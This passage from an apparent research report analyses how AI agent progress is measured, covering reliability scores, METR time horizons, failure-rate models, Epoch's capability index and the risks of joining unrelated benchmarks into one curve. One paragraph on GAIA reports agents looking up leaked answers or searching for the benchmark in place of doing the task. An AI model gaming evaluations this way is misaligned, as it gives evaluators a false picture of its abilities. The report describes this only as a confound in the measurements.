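Overall reliability also had less room to improve, because it started at 0.73 and can't exceed 1. It is fairer to compare how much of each measure's shortfall from 1 disappears. Between the two groups in the table, the failure rate falls by about 65% and the shortfall in reliability by about 44%. Reliability still lags, but by much less than the raw gains of 0.44 in success rate and 0.12 in reliability suggest.

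In their defence, the researchers say they fixed the list of metrics before running the experiments. That protects against choosing metrics to suit the conclusion, but it doesn't remove a ceiling.

They also answer the opposite objection, that measuring reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that is always right is trivially consistent, but argue that current models are far from that, and that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The tracker's individual metrics support this last point better than its overall score does. Three agents with an accuracy of 79% or 80% have almost the same overall reliability, from 0.84 to 0.86, but their discrimination scores are 0.54, 0.65 and 0.66.

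Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The agent that scored 0.54 is the most accurate on the leaderboard. It gets four tasks in five right, but its confidence hardly distinguishes its successes from its failures. This is stronger evidence of a lag than the overall score, because a higher success rate doesn't by itself raise or lower discrimination.

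### Are two benchmarks enough?

Two benchmarks can show that some agents are unreliable, but they are too few to estimate how fast AI agents in general are becoming reliable. Rabanser and colleagues list the narrow choice of tasks as a limitation, and their two benchmarks show different rates of improvement. The τ-bench score covers only 26 airline tasks, so a single task changes accuracy by nearly four percentage points. *E-Bench* also finds, on different tasks, that agents often succeed only some of the time, but it doesn't measure change over time.

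Bad answer keys can distort measures of reliability as well as accuracy. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Almost all agents had better predictability on the 26 clean tasks than on the original 50.

They also used a single harness for each benchmark, and a different one could change the results. A deployed product's harness might require confirmation before every payment or run a second check on the result.

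Differences in temperature settings may explain some of the newer models' inconsistency. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and the researchers set it to zero where they could. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These didn't offer that option, so they ran with their usual settings. This probably isn't the main cause of the inconsistency, since the study found reasoning models generally more reliable than the others.

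Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same family. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another possible cause of inconsistency to explain this, that larger models may have more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Taking a different approach can be harmless, or useful when the usual one is blocked, but it lowers the consistency score. The researchers therefore suggest leaving out the part of the score that measures this variation where variety is welcome.

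### Newer models on the tracker

For the final version, the researchers added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton reports that all four were noticeably more accurate and that the general trend held. Reliability again improved a little on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker does not yet include later models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether the lag continued through the second half of 2026.

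The GAIA result should be read with some caution because the test software changed in the same update. Previously, a file in the agents' working directory contained the correct answer, a file path revealed the name of the benchmark, and copies of the answers were available online. Princeton closed all three leaks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, an earlier project from the same group, had already reported agents searching for the benchmark instead of doing the task. An agent that looks up an answer gets it right every time, so the leaks could have raised consistency as well as accuracy.

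The researchers also repaired a fault that had made agents fail every task with an Excel file. An agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect score under the consistency formula. With the fault repaired, an agent may solve these tasks on some attempts and fail on others, which makes it more accurate but less consistent. Unless the older agents were also run with the repaired software, part of the flat trend on GAIA could come from these changes rather than from the models.

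### When accuracy might be enough

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think an agent would need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999% to work unsupervised on tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day gets about ten wrong every day at 99% accuracy, and about one at 99.9%. Their essay acknowledges that reliability might stop mattering if accuracy rises far enough, and that for other work people can perhaps live with unpredictable errors 1% of the time.

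They also point out that reliability could be rising quickly even if it is rising more slowly than accuracy. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. Going from 99% to 99.9% would then take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%, even though the gain on a chart is a tenth of the size. This is their judgement, and their results can't test it because current agents are too far from 99%.

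A person who reviews every result can use an agent long before it succeeds every time. A programmer who reads each suggested change before accepting it loses a few minutes to a bad one, but an agent that changes bookings on its own can charge a customer before anyone sees the mistake.

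## Why long tasks fail more often

Long tasks can fail more often because every extra step is another chance to go wrong. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 200-step task only 13% of the time. Small gains in accuracy per step can therefore let an agent finish much longer tasks. This simple account fits METR's early results fairly well but its later ones badly.

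### Small errors over many steps

If each step succeeds with probability p, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps, H, that a system can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
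|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it doubles the number of steps a model can complete in a row at the same overall success rate. Doubling that number again takes 99.75% accuracy, and the next doubling takes about 99.87%. The length of the chain can therefore grow exponentially while the gains in accuracy per step shrink.

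The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, whatever happened before, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The second assumption doesn't hold when an agent runs its program, notices a typo and fixes it.

### A half-life for agents

METR's tasks aren't divided into steps, but each has a length, measured by how long it takes a human. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that time. The agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time, would then work like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

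This is also why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work as reliably. If each day's work independently has a 50% chance of success, both days succeed only 25% of the time.

Under this model, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) = 0.32 of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it, and each further nine of reliability makes the horizon ten times shorter. Ord found that the model fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two, but he did not run a formal comparison. The 80% horizons provide a simple check:

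| AI model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older tasks) | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

The predicted 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is close to the measured one. The measured horizons are about 70% shorter than predicted for the two Opus models and at least 40% shorter for Mythos Preview.

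Any one of these gaps could be partly noise. METR gives an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon. At the bottom of that range, the predicted 80% horizon would be 35 minutes, close to the measured 27 minutes. But all four measured values are below the prediction, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Do agents fail less as they go on?

Perhaps agents fail mostly near the start. One that misreads the instructions is lost immediately, while one that has understood the project and has working tests can catch its later mistakes. Hamilton (2026) looked for this pattern by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task:

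success = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

t is the task's length and λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every AI model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For the people METR had timed, it was about 0.37. At κ = 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is much closer to the newer results in the table.

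This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He had expected Opus 4.5 to have an especially low κ because its 80% horizon was so short, but its κ was about the same as other models'. This puzzled him, and he suspects noise.

However, a curve drawn through many tasks can't show whether the failure rate changes during a single task. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task, but its half-life is 15 minutes on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about 66 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 11 minutes, a sixth as long. The agent seems to fail less as time passes only because most of its successes on longer tasks come from the half with the 16-hour half-life.

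Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a METR-style curve could always arise this way if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. The last three models in the table meet that condition, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet narrowly misses it. The human curve has a similar weakness because it mixes people of different ability.

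Repeated runs give better evidence. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one run of a two-hour task. If the rate falls as a task goes on, failure is less likely in the second hour than in the first, so two one-hour runs should both succeed less often than one two-hour run.

Zhao found no AI model for which METR's data clearly showed the failure rate per minute of task time falling as tasks got longer. For the median model on the revised tasks, succeeding at two one-hour tasks was about as likely as succeeding at one 1.6-hour task. With a constant failure rate, the single task would be two hours long, so this result points towards a rising rate. The evidence for a rise was fairly consistent for the five best models in the older data. In the newer data, that evidence disappeared for all ten of the best models when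 Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

The comparison also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. METR's data can't confirm either assumption. A rising failure rate could mean only that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time humans need. Zhao's results are therefore a good reason to doubt that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task, but not enough to conclude that they become more likely to fail.

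### How the curve affects the 80% horizon

METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately. It calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve, using the formula in METR (2026):

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

β is the steepness of the curve. At β = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a shallower curve makes it shorter still.

Failures on easy tasks shorten a model's 80% horizon, but they can lengthen its 50% horizon by making the fitted curve shallower. When METR removed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, while its 50% horizon fell. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.10 to more than 0.22, although the results on longer tasks had not changed. Fitting other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%.

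Difficulty may not rise smoothly with the time a task takes a human, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI models. Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, a small change in success rate can change a model's time horizon a lot. The 80% horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (15 minutes) and Opus 4.5 (27 minutes) both fall there.

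The size of the correction is also in dispute. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimated 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15. A statistician who works with METR replied that he had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models.

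The two estimates differ by a factor of roughly 20. The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in METR's guesses of how long tasks take people as real differences in difficulty. His own calculation used only tasks that people had completed, which seems safer but leaves out most of the longest tasks.

### When a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave AI models a list that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

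Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69, so accuracy must have fallen along the way.

Either the longer input or the models' own errors could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models still had near-perfect accuracy at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because training teaches a language model to produce a likely continuation, and the likely continuation of a record full of errors contains more errors.

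Letting the models reason before answering solved the problem, though making them larger did not. At turn 100, versions of Qwen3 that wrote out intermediate steps were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Many of today's agents reason this way, so self-conditioning may explain fewer of their failures on long tasks than it did for earlier systems.

The researchers then gave reasoning models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. The formula above implies that GPT-5 was about 99.99% accurate per step and Claude Sonnet 4 about 99.95%. That difference of 0.04 percentage points made GPT-5's list five times as long.

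Adding up a list is a poor substitute for a day of programming. A one-line program would do it perfectly, and several people could split the list between them, so METR wouldn't count it as a long task. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on such sums as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. But they also found self-conditioning on more realistic tests, including GAIA's research questions.

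The closest later test partly supports them. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the smaller Qwen3-8B process 400 records without reasoning first. For each record, the model had to write a running count, add two numbers and flag any code it had seen before. In 20 runs, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's past answers, and the model carried the wrong count forward every time. When a reminder of the correct count came before each message, the model always recovered within two steps.

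This confirms that a mistake can persist, but not that it causes further mistakes. The model kept adding 1 correctly to the wrong number, and the scoring used by Sinha and colleagues would have counted those additions as right.

Serval's results also suggest that later steps can be harder because they depend on more earlier material. After step 200, the model made errors in spotting repeated codes about six times as often as before, while its arithmetic errors showed no clear rise. It didn't miss more repeats of codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier, but it missed many from 150 steps earlier, which could only occur late in the task. It also wrongly flagged more new codes as repeats.

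### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

An agent that files tax returns or administers servers may need to succeed at least 99% of the time. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. An agent that succeeded on all 300 would only just rule out a failure rate above 1%. If it failed three, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 97% to 99.8%.

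METR's whole collection, at 228 tasks, is smaller than a single band would need to be.

To measure a 99% horizon, METR would also need far fewer than one faulty task in a hundred. If 2% of the tasks had a faulty scoring program or impossible instructions, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. According to METR, the tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people on them.

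Estimates of the 99% horizon therefore come from extending a curve beyond the data. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, three common curves give these results:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made the same extrapolation from METR's curve and also got less than a minute. It warned that there is too little data to support estimates at such high success rates.

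The existing results don't settle which curve is right. Hamilton compared METR's curve with the Weibull curve on 14 language models, and each curve fitted better for seven. Yet Ord calculates that the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. He finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

A low 99% horizon is also hard to interpret without knowing how reliably people complete the same tasks. Epoch AI points out that the people METR timed succeeded on nearly all of the four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour ones. Some gave up because they were bored or because the pay rewarded moving on, so their failures don't show how reliable a motivated professional would be.

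### Whether the 80% horizon grows as fast

The first version of METR's study gave almost identical doubling times for the two horizons, 212 days at 50% success and 213 at 80%. Ord's original model explains this, because halving the failure rate doubles every horizon.

The 50% horizon then began to grow faster than the 80% horizon. On the older tasks, the 50% horizon grew 4.9-fold in the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 119 days. The 80% horizon grew 1.8-fold over the same period, doubling every 322 days.

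Much of that gap has since closed. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew at least 16-fold and the 80% horizon about 12-fold. But some of the narrowing isn't progress, because METR changed its tasks in between and its March 2026 correction generally raised the 80% horizons.

METR still considers the two trends very similar and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow them. That is reasonable as long as β stays about the same from one model to the next. But the similarity is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, because the two doubling times would have to be identical if every AI model had the same β. Nguyen and Fithian also confirmed, on nearly all of their measures, METR's finding that curves with a shared β predict unseen results better. The slow growth of the 80% horizon in 2025 may therefore come more from noise in the fitted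 slopes than from a real lag in reliability.

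## Putting different benchmarks on one scale

The 50% and 80% horizons are both measured in human working time, but most of the other measures discussed so far have no common unit. A BrowseComp score, for example, can't be compared directly with a translator's seconds per word. There have been two serious attempts at a common unit. Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one capability score, and METR has tried to express results from other fields as the length of task a model can complete.

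### Comparing models that never took the same test

Two models released years apart are hard to compare directly, because a test that suits one is usually far too easy or too hard for the other. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. METR's curve has the same shape, but METR gets a task's difficulty by timing people on it, while here the difficulty comes from the models' scores.

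Suppose an older model has taken only an easy test, with a score of 50%, and a newer one has taken only a hard test, with a score of 73%. A third model took both and scored 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1 and we set the difficulty of the easy test at 0, the calculation goes like this:

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| Older model, 50% on the easy test | Its capability is 0 |
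| Third model, 88% on the easy test | Its capability is 2 |
| Third model, 27% on the hard test | The hard test's difficulty is 3 |
| Newer model, 73% on the hard test | Its capability is 4 |

The newer model is 4 units ahead of the older one, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts that the newer model would get about 98% on the easy test, which it wasn't given, and that the older one would get about 5% on the hard test, which it wasn't given either.

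The comparison depends entirely on the third model, so a fluke in either of its results would shift the answer. One shared model also isn't enough to estimate the slope of the hard test. If that slope is 2 instead of 1, the estimated difficulty of the hard test becomes 2.5 and the newer model's capability becomes 3, which cuts the lead by a quarter.

Fitting real data requires many such links. Ho and colleagues kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks, then estimated every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together from 1,324 scores. The scores span 179 models and 38 benchmarks and cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

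The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this approach to data that Epoch keeps updating. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. Google DeepMind paid for the original paper and employs two of its five authors, but Epoch owns and runs the index.

### The index from 2023 to 2026

These values come from data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, before GPT-6 Astra was available:

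| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

An earlier edition put GPT-4 at 125.8. Old models' values shift slightly because Epoch re-estimates everything whenever new results arrive. The values in the last two rows are too close to tell which model is more capable.

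GPT-5 scores about 24 points higher than GPT-4, but the best score rose by less than 1.5 points in the first 13 months after GPT-4's release. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two joined straight lines to the scores of 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. The lines fit best when they meet at 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

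The evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for its size or date. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on resampled data, the 90% intervals were 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the size of the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Ho and colleagues also found that growth was 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, just short of the doubling they required to count it as an acceleration. Their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none.

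Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several curves by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures: the index, METR's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics tests. Many of the same models appear in all three, so the findings are not independent.

The likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models. When Epoch AI separated them from other models, the best score for reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the others. Each trend was close to a straight line, so this looks more like a switch to a faster method than progress that keeps accelerating. If the reasoning-model trend continues, a new record set at the end of 2026 would be about 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176.

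### What a capability score can't tell us

A score on Epoch's index has meaning only in comparison with other scores. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, and could just as well have chosen 0 and 1. A score 19% higher than GPT-4's therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 19% more capable, and a doubling time for the index would be meaningless.

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability*, an essay on the problem of finding a unit, argues that the spacing depends on the statistical model, as it does with IQ. Stretching the upper part of the scale would keep every model in the same order but turn a straight line into a curve. Ho and colleagues tried a formula in which scores rise in a straight line between 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well as the S-shaped one, so the scores alone can't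 determine the spacing.

The index also gets less precise when its tests become too easy. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified model that estimates an index value from one score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A score of 50% gives an index value of 161.6 with an uncertainty of 0.75 points, while a score of 95% gives 176 with an uncertainty of 4 points.

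Using a single scale also means assuming that one number can describe a model, and this assumption works fairly well. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models and found an average correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Correlations between tests in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, were at least as high as those between tests in the same category. But newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, which alone would produce high correlations, even between largely unrelated skills.

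The exceptions follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. They cite an analysis whose author needed a second number to describe this pattern and called it "Claudiness", meaning good at code but poor at vision and mathematics.

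Epoch AI publishes separate scores for software, mathematics and cybersecurity, but its *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them to assess long-term trends in different fields.

The result also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though no model had answered a new question. Ho and colleagues tested how much the selection affects their result by dropping random sets of benchmarks 100 times. In 95% of cases, the yearly rate of progress stayed within about 20% of their main estimate.

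### Few links to the systems of 2019

The standard index starts in 2023. For its study of acceleration, Epoch relaxed its rules to include older models, but it found only two data points for 2019 and 2020, so it started the series in December 2021. The early values are still very uncertain. Megatron-Turing NLG, an unreleased model from Microsoft and Nvidia that Epoch dates to January 2022, has an uncertainty interval of 94 to 127, which includes GPT-4's score.

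Including the older models also lowers the estimated rate of improvement. In the units Ho and colleagues use, the best score rose by 0.55 a year from 2023 onward, but by 0.42 a year when they added the earlier data.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a similar scale to track the price of AI services, and addresses the problem of linking eras more explicitly. It first fits ten anchor benchmarks that connect older and newer models and can still distinguish between recent ones. This strengthens the links, but it can't fill in results for systems that were never tested on these benchmarks.

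Translation engines and voice assistants are the clearest omissions, because the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list include no test of translation or conversation. The closest are a test of story writing and a test of understanding long fiction. DeepResearch Bench grades whole reports, but Ho and colleagues use only its score for citation accuracy.

Some measures are missing from Epoch AI's index partly because of their format. The index needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI left out Elo-style ratings, which rank systems by who wins direct comparisons and are used in popular chatbot rankings. Measures in minutes of conversation or seconds of editing wouldn't fit either. The index is also meant to capture general capability, so a highly specialised model may score low even if it is excellent at its one job.

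### Human working time outside software

Human working time is measured in units that people can understand without knowing any of the models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines whether the growth in METR's software series also appears in other domains. METR collected published scores rather than running new tests, and estimated how long the tasks take people.

Where scores were available for individual tasks or difficulty levels, METR fitted a curve much as it does for its own tasks, with an adjustment for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Many leaderboards give only an overall percentage. For those, METR assumed that success falls with task length at the average rate in its software series, then calculated the horizon that would produce the published score.

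| Field | Benchmarks | Where the human times come from | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research | METR's own tasks | Mostly timed professionals | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | Experts who answered them | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Contest mathematics | MATH, Mock AIME | One researcher's attempts; exam time limits | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
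| Contest programming | LiveCodeBench | A rule of thumb | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer visually | OSWorld, WebArena | Recorded demonstrations | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Tesla's driver-assistance software | Distance and assumed speed | – | About 20 months |

(The ranges for science, mathematics and programming describe the group as a whole.)

The software series is therefore not an outlier among tests of reasoning, but time horizons differ greatly in length. A horizon "40 to 100 times shorter" than 100 minutes is only 1 to 2.5 minutes. These figures are now well out of date, though METR still expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

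OSWorld's tasks are fairly easy for people. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that people complete about 73% of them, with a median time of 112 seconds. Poor mouse control may explain much of the models' trouble. OSWorld's designers examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75%, often after the model had planned the right steps. This explanation is less convincing for WebArena, where models did poorly even though they could read a web page's underlying code. On both benchmarks, the models' time horizon grew about as fast as it did on software tasks, but was about two years behind.

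METR calculated the horizon differently for driving. It took the average distance between driver takeovers, converted it into minutes, and multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69. A car that needs help once an hour on average has a horizon of about 42 minutes. This calculation uses the half-life model from the discussion of long tasks.

Tesla's slower progress does not show that driving itself is harder to improve at. METR believes Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary figures. Tesla owners may also switch the software on only where they expect it to work. Progress in driving may look slow because driving is the only entry in the table measured in ordinary use. METR acknowledges that developers can easily train on benchmark tasks, which could make progress faster on benchmarks than on real work.

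### When task length is a poor guide

The conversion works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Questions about videos mostly fail this condition. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. But a question about an hour-long film may need only two scenes, and a person can skip to them. METR concluded that a time horizon may not be the right measure for video questions.

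Many benchmarks also cover only a narrow range of task lengths, so estimating a model's horizon often requires an assumption about how quickly its success rate falls on tasks longer than those tested. Suppose every problem on a test takes a person 10 minutes and a model solves 90% of them. METR usually assumes that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8, which gives a horizon of just over two hours. If each doubling divides the odds by 3 instead, the horizon is 40 minutes.

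METR found an error of this kind on LiveCodeBench, where success rates fell much faster with task length than METR had assumed. Using only overall scores exaggerated the best models' time horizons and made the trend too steep. On GPQA Diamond, the time humans needed for a question stopped predicting whether models would succeed as their scores approached the maximum, so the best models had no reliable horizon.

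The human times are often rough estimates as well. For MATH, the researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he used times he remembered from preparing for job interviews: 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. As with METR's own tasks, an error in only the hard problems' times would change the doubling time.

### Which measures fit either scale

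The two scales agree well for software. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' METR horizons. Their conversion formula gives horizons of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5, while METR's original estimates were 5.4 and 137 minutes. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

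This doesn't extend to other fields, because the formula gives each model a single horizon. METR's study found that the same generation of models could have a horizon of an hour or two in mathematics and only a minute or two when operating a computer.

For the measures in this report, the position is as follows:

| Measure | Capability index | Human working time |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of translations | No: the texts change, and early engines took none of the other tests | No: a long text can be many short tasks |
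| Time to edit | No: it is not a score between 0 and 1 | No: it measures the work left for a person |
| Conversation length and user ratings | No: too few links to other tests | No: the minutes don't measure difficulty |
| Multi-turn and memory tests | Possible, given enough shared models | Only if someone times people on them |
| GAIA | Possible | Roughly, over a narrow range |
| BrowseComp | Possible | Poorly: people gave up on most questions |
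| Graded research reports | Partly, through citation accuracy | Only with reliable human times |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | Yes, using estimated times |
| METR's software tasks | Through the fitted conversion | Yes |
| pass^k and other reliability scores | Possible as separate tests | Partly, through the 80% horizon |

"Possible" means that the scores have a suitable form, not that anyone has checked whether they fit. Reliability may not fit, because an agent can become more accurate without becoming more consistent, and a scale with one number per model can't show that difference.

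Time to edit measures the seconds of skilled human work left after the machine has finished, so it falls as translation improves, while METR's horizon rises. It is the easiest metric to put in the wrong place on a common scale because it is already in units of human time. If a draft takes 2 seconds per word to correct, we still can't infer the longest document the system could translate without help.

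## The argument that all this is one curve

METR's scale of working hours and Epoch AI's scale of capability points each connect part of the record from 2019 to 2025, while a popular argument connects all of it. Machines first translated sentences, then held conversations for minutes, and then did hours of skilled work. On this view, one quantity has grown exponentially through several generations of technology, so it will probably keep growing.

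The argument has evidence behind it. METR's series alone covers more than 13 doublings, and by 2025 one model could do all three kinds of task. David Rein explained on AXRP that METR wanted a single measure because researchers used to show progress by noting that the tests of 2025 were much harder than those of 2017, which left everyone to judge how much harder. Measuring how long tasks take people puts both on one scale, from the language tests of the 2010s, which mostly took a few seconds, to today's programming tasks, which take hours.

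The argument needs five premises:

1. Every point on the curve measures the same quantity.
2. The points come from the same kind of system, used in the same way.
3. A system that passes a test has done the work that the test represents.
4. Nobody chose the tests, even unintentionally, because they show growth.
5. The shape of the curve will persist.

### Do the points measure the same quantity?

It is easy to draw a convincing curve from points that have nothing to do with each other. Take these three:

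- **August 2019:** a translated sentence. Professionals need roughly 5 seconds per word to translate from scratch, so a 20-word sentence counts as 100 seconds.
- **August 2021:** a ten-minute chat with one of the Alexa Prize chatbots.
- **November 2025:** a task of 320 minutes, the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5.

The length grows sixfold in the 24 months from the sentence to the chat, doubling every 9.3 months, and 32-fold in the 51 months from the chat to the task, doubling every 10.2 months. Over the whole period it doubles every 9.9 months, and the three points lie almost on a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

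The line is meaningless because its points measure different things. The 100 seconds are a translator's working time, the ten minutes are how long someone was willing to keep talking to a chatbot, and the 320 minutes are the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The chat could just as well be plotted at 2017, when the winning chatbot already averaged over ten minutes in the finals.

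The choice of a sentence is arbitrary too. The engine that translated it could also translate a single word, or a 500-word article one sentence at a time. Changing only that point gives these results:

| Starting task in 2019 | Human time | Doublings to 320 minutes | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 5 seconds | 11.9 | 6.3 months |
| A 20-word sentence | 100 seconds | 7.6 | 9.9 months |
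| A 500-word article | 42 minutes | 2.9 | 25.5 months |

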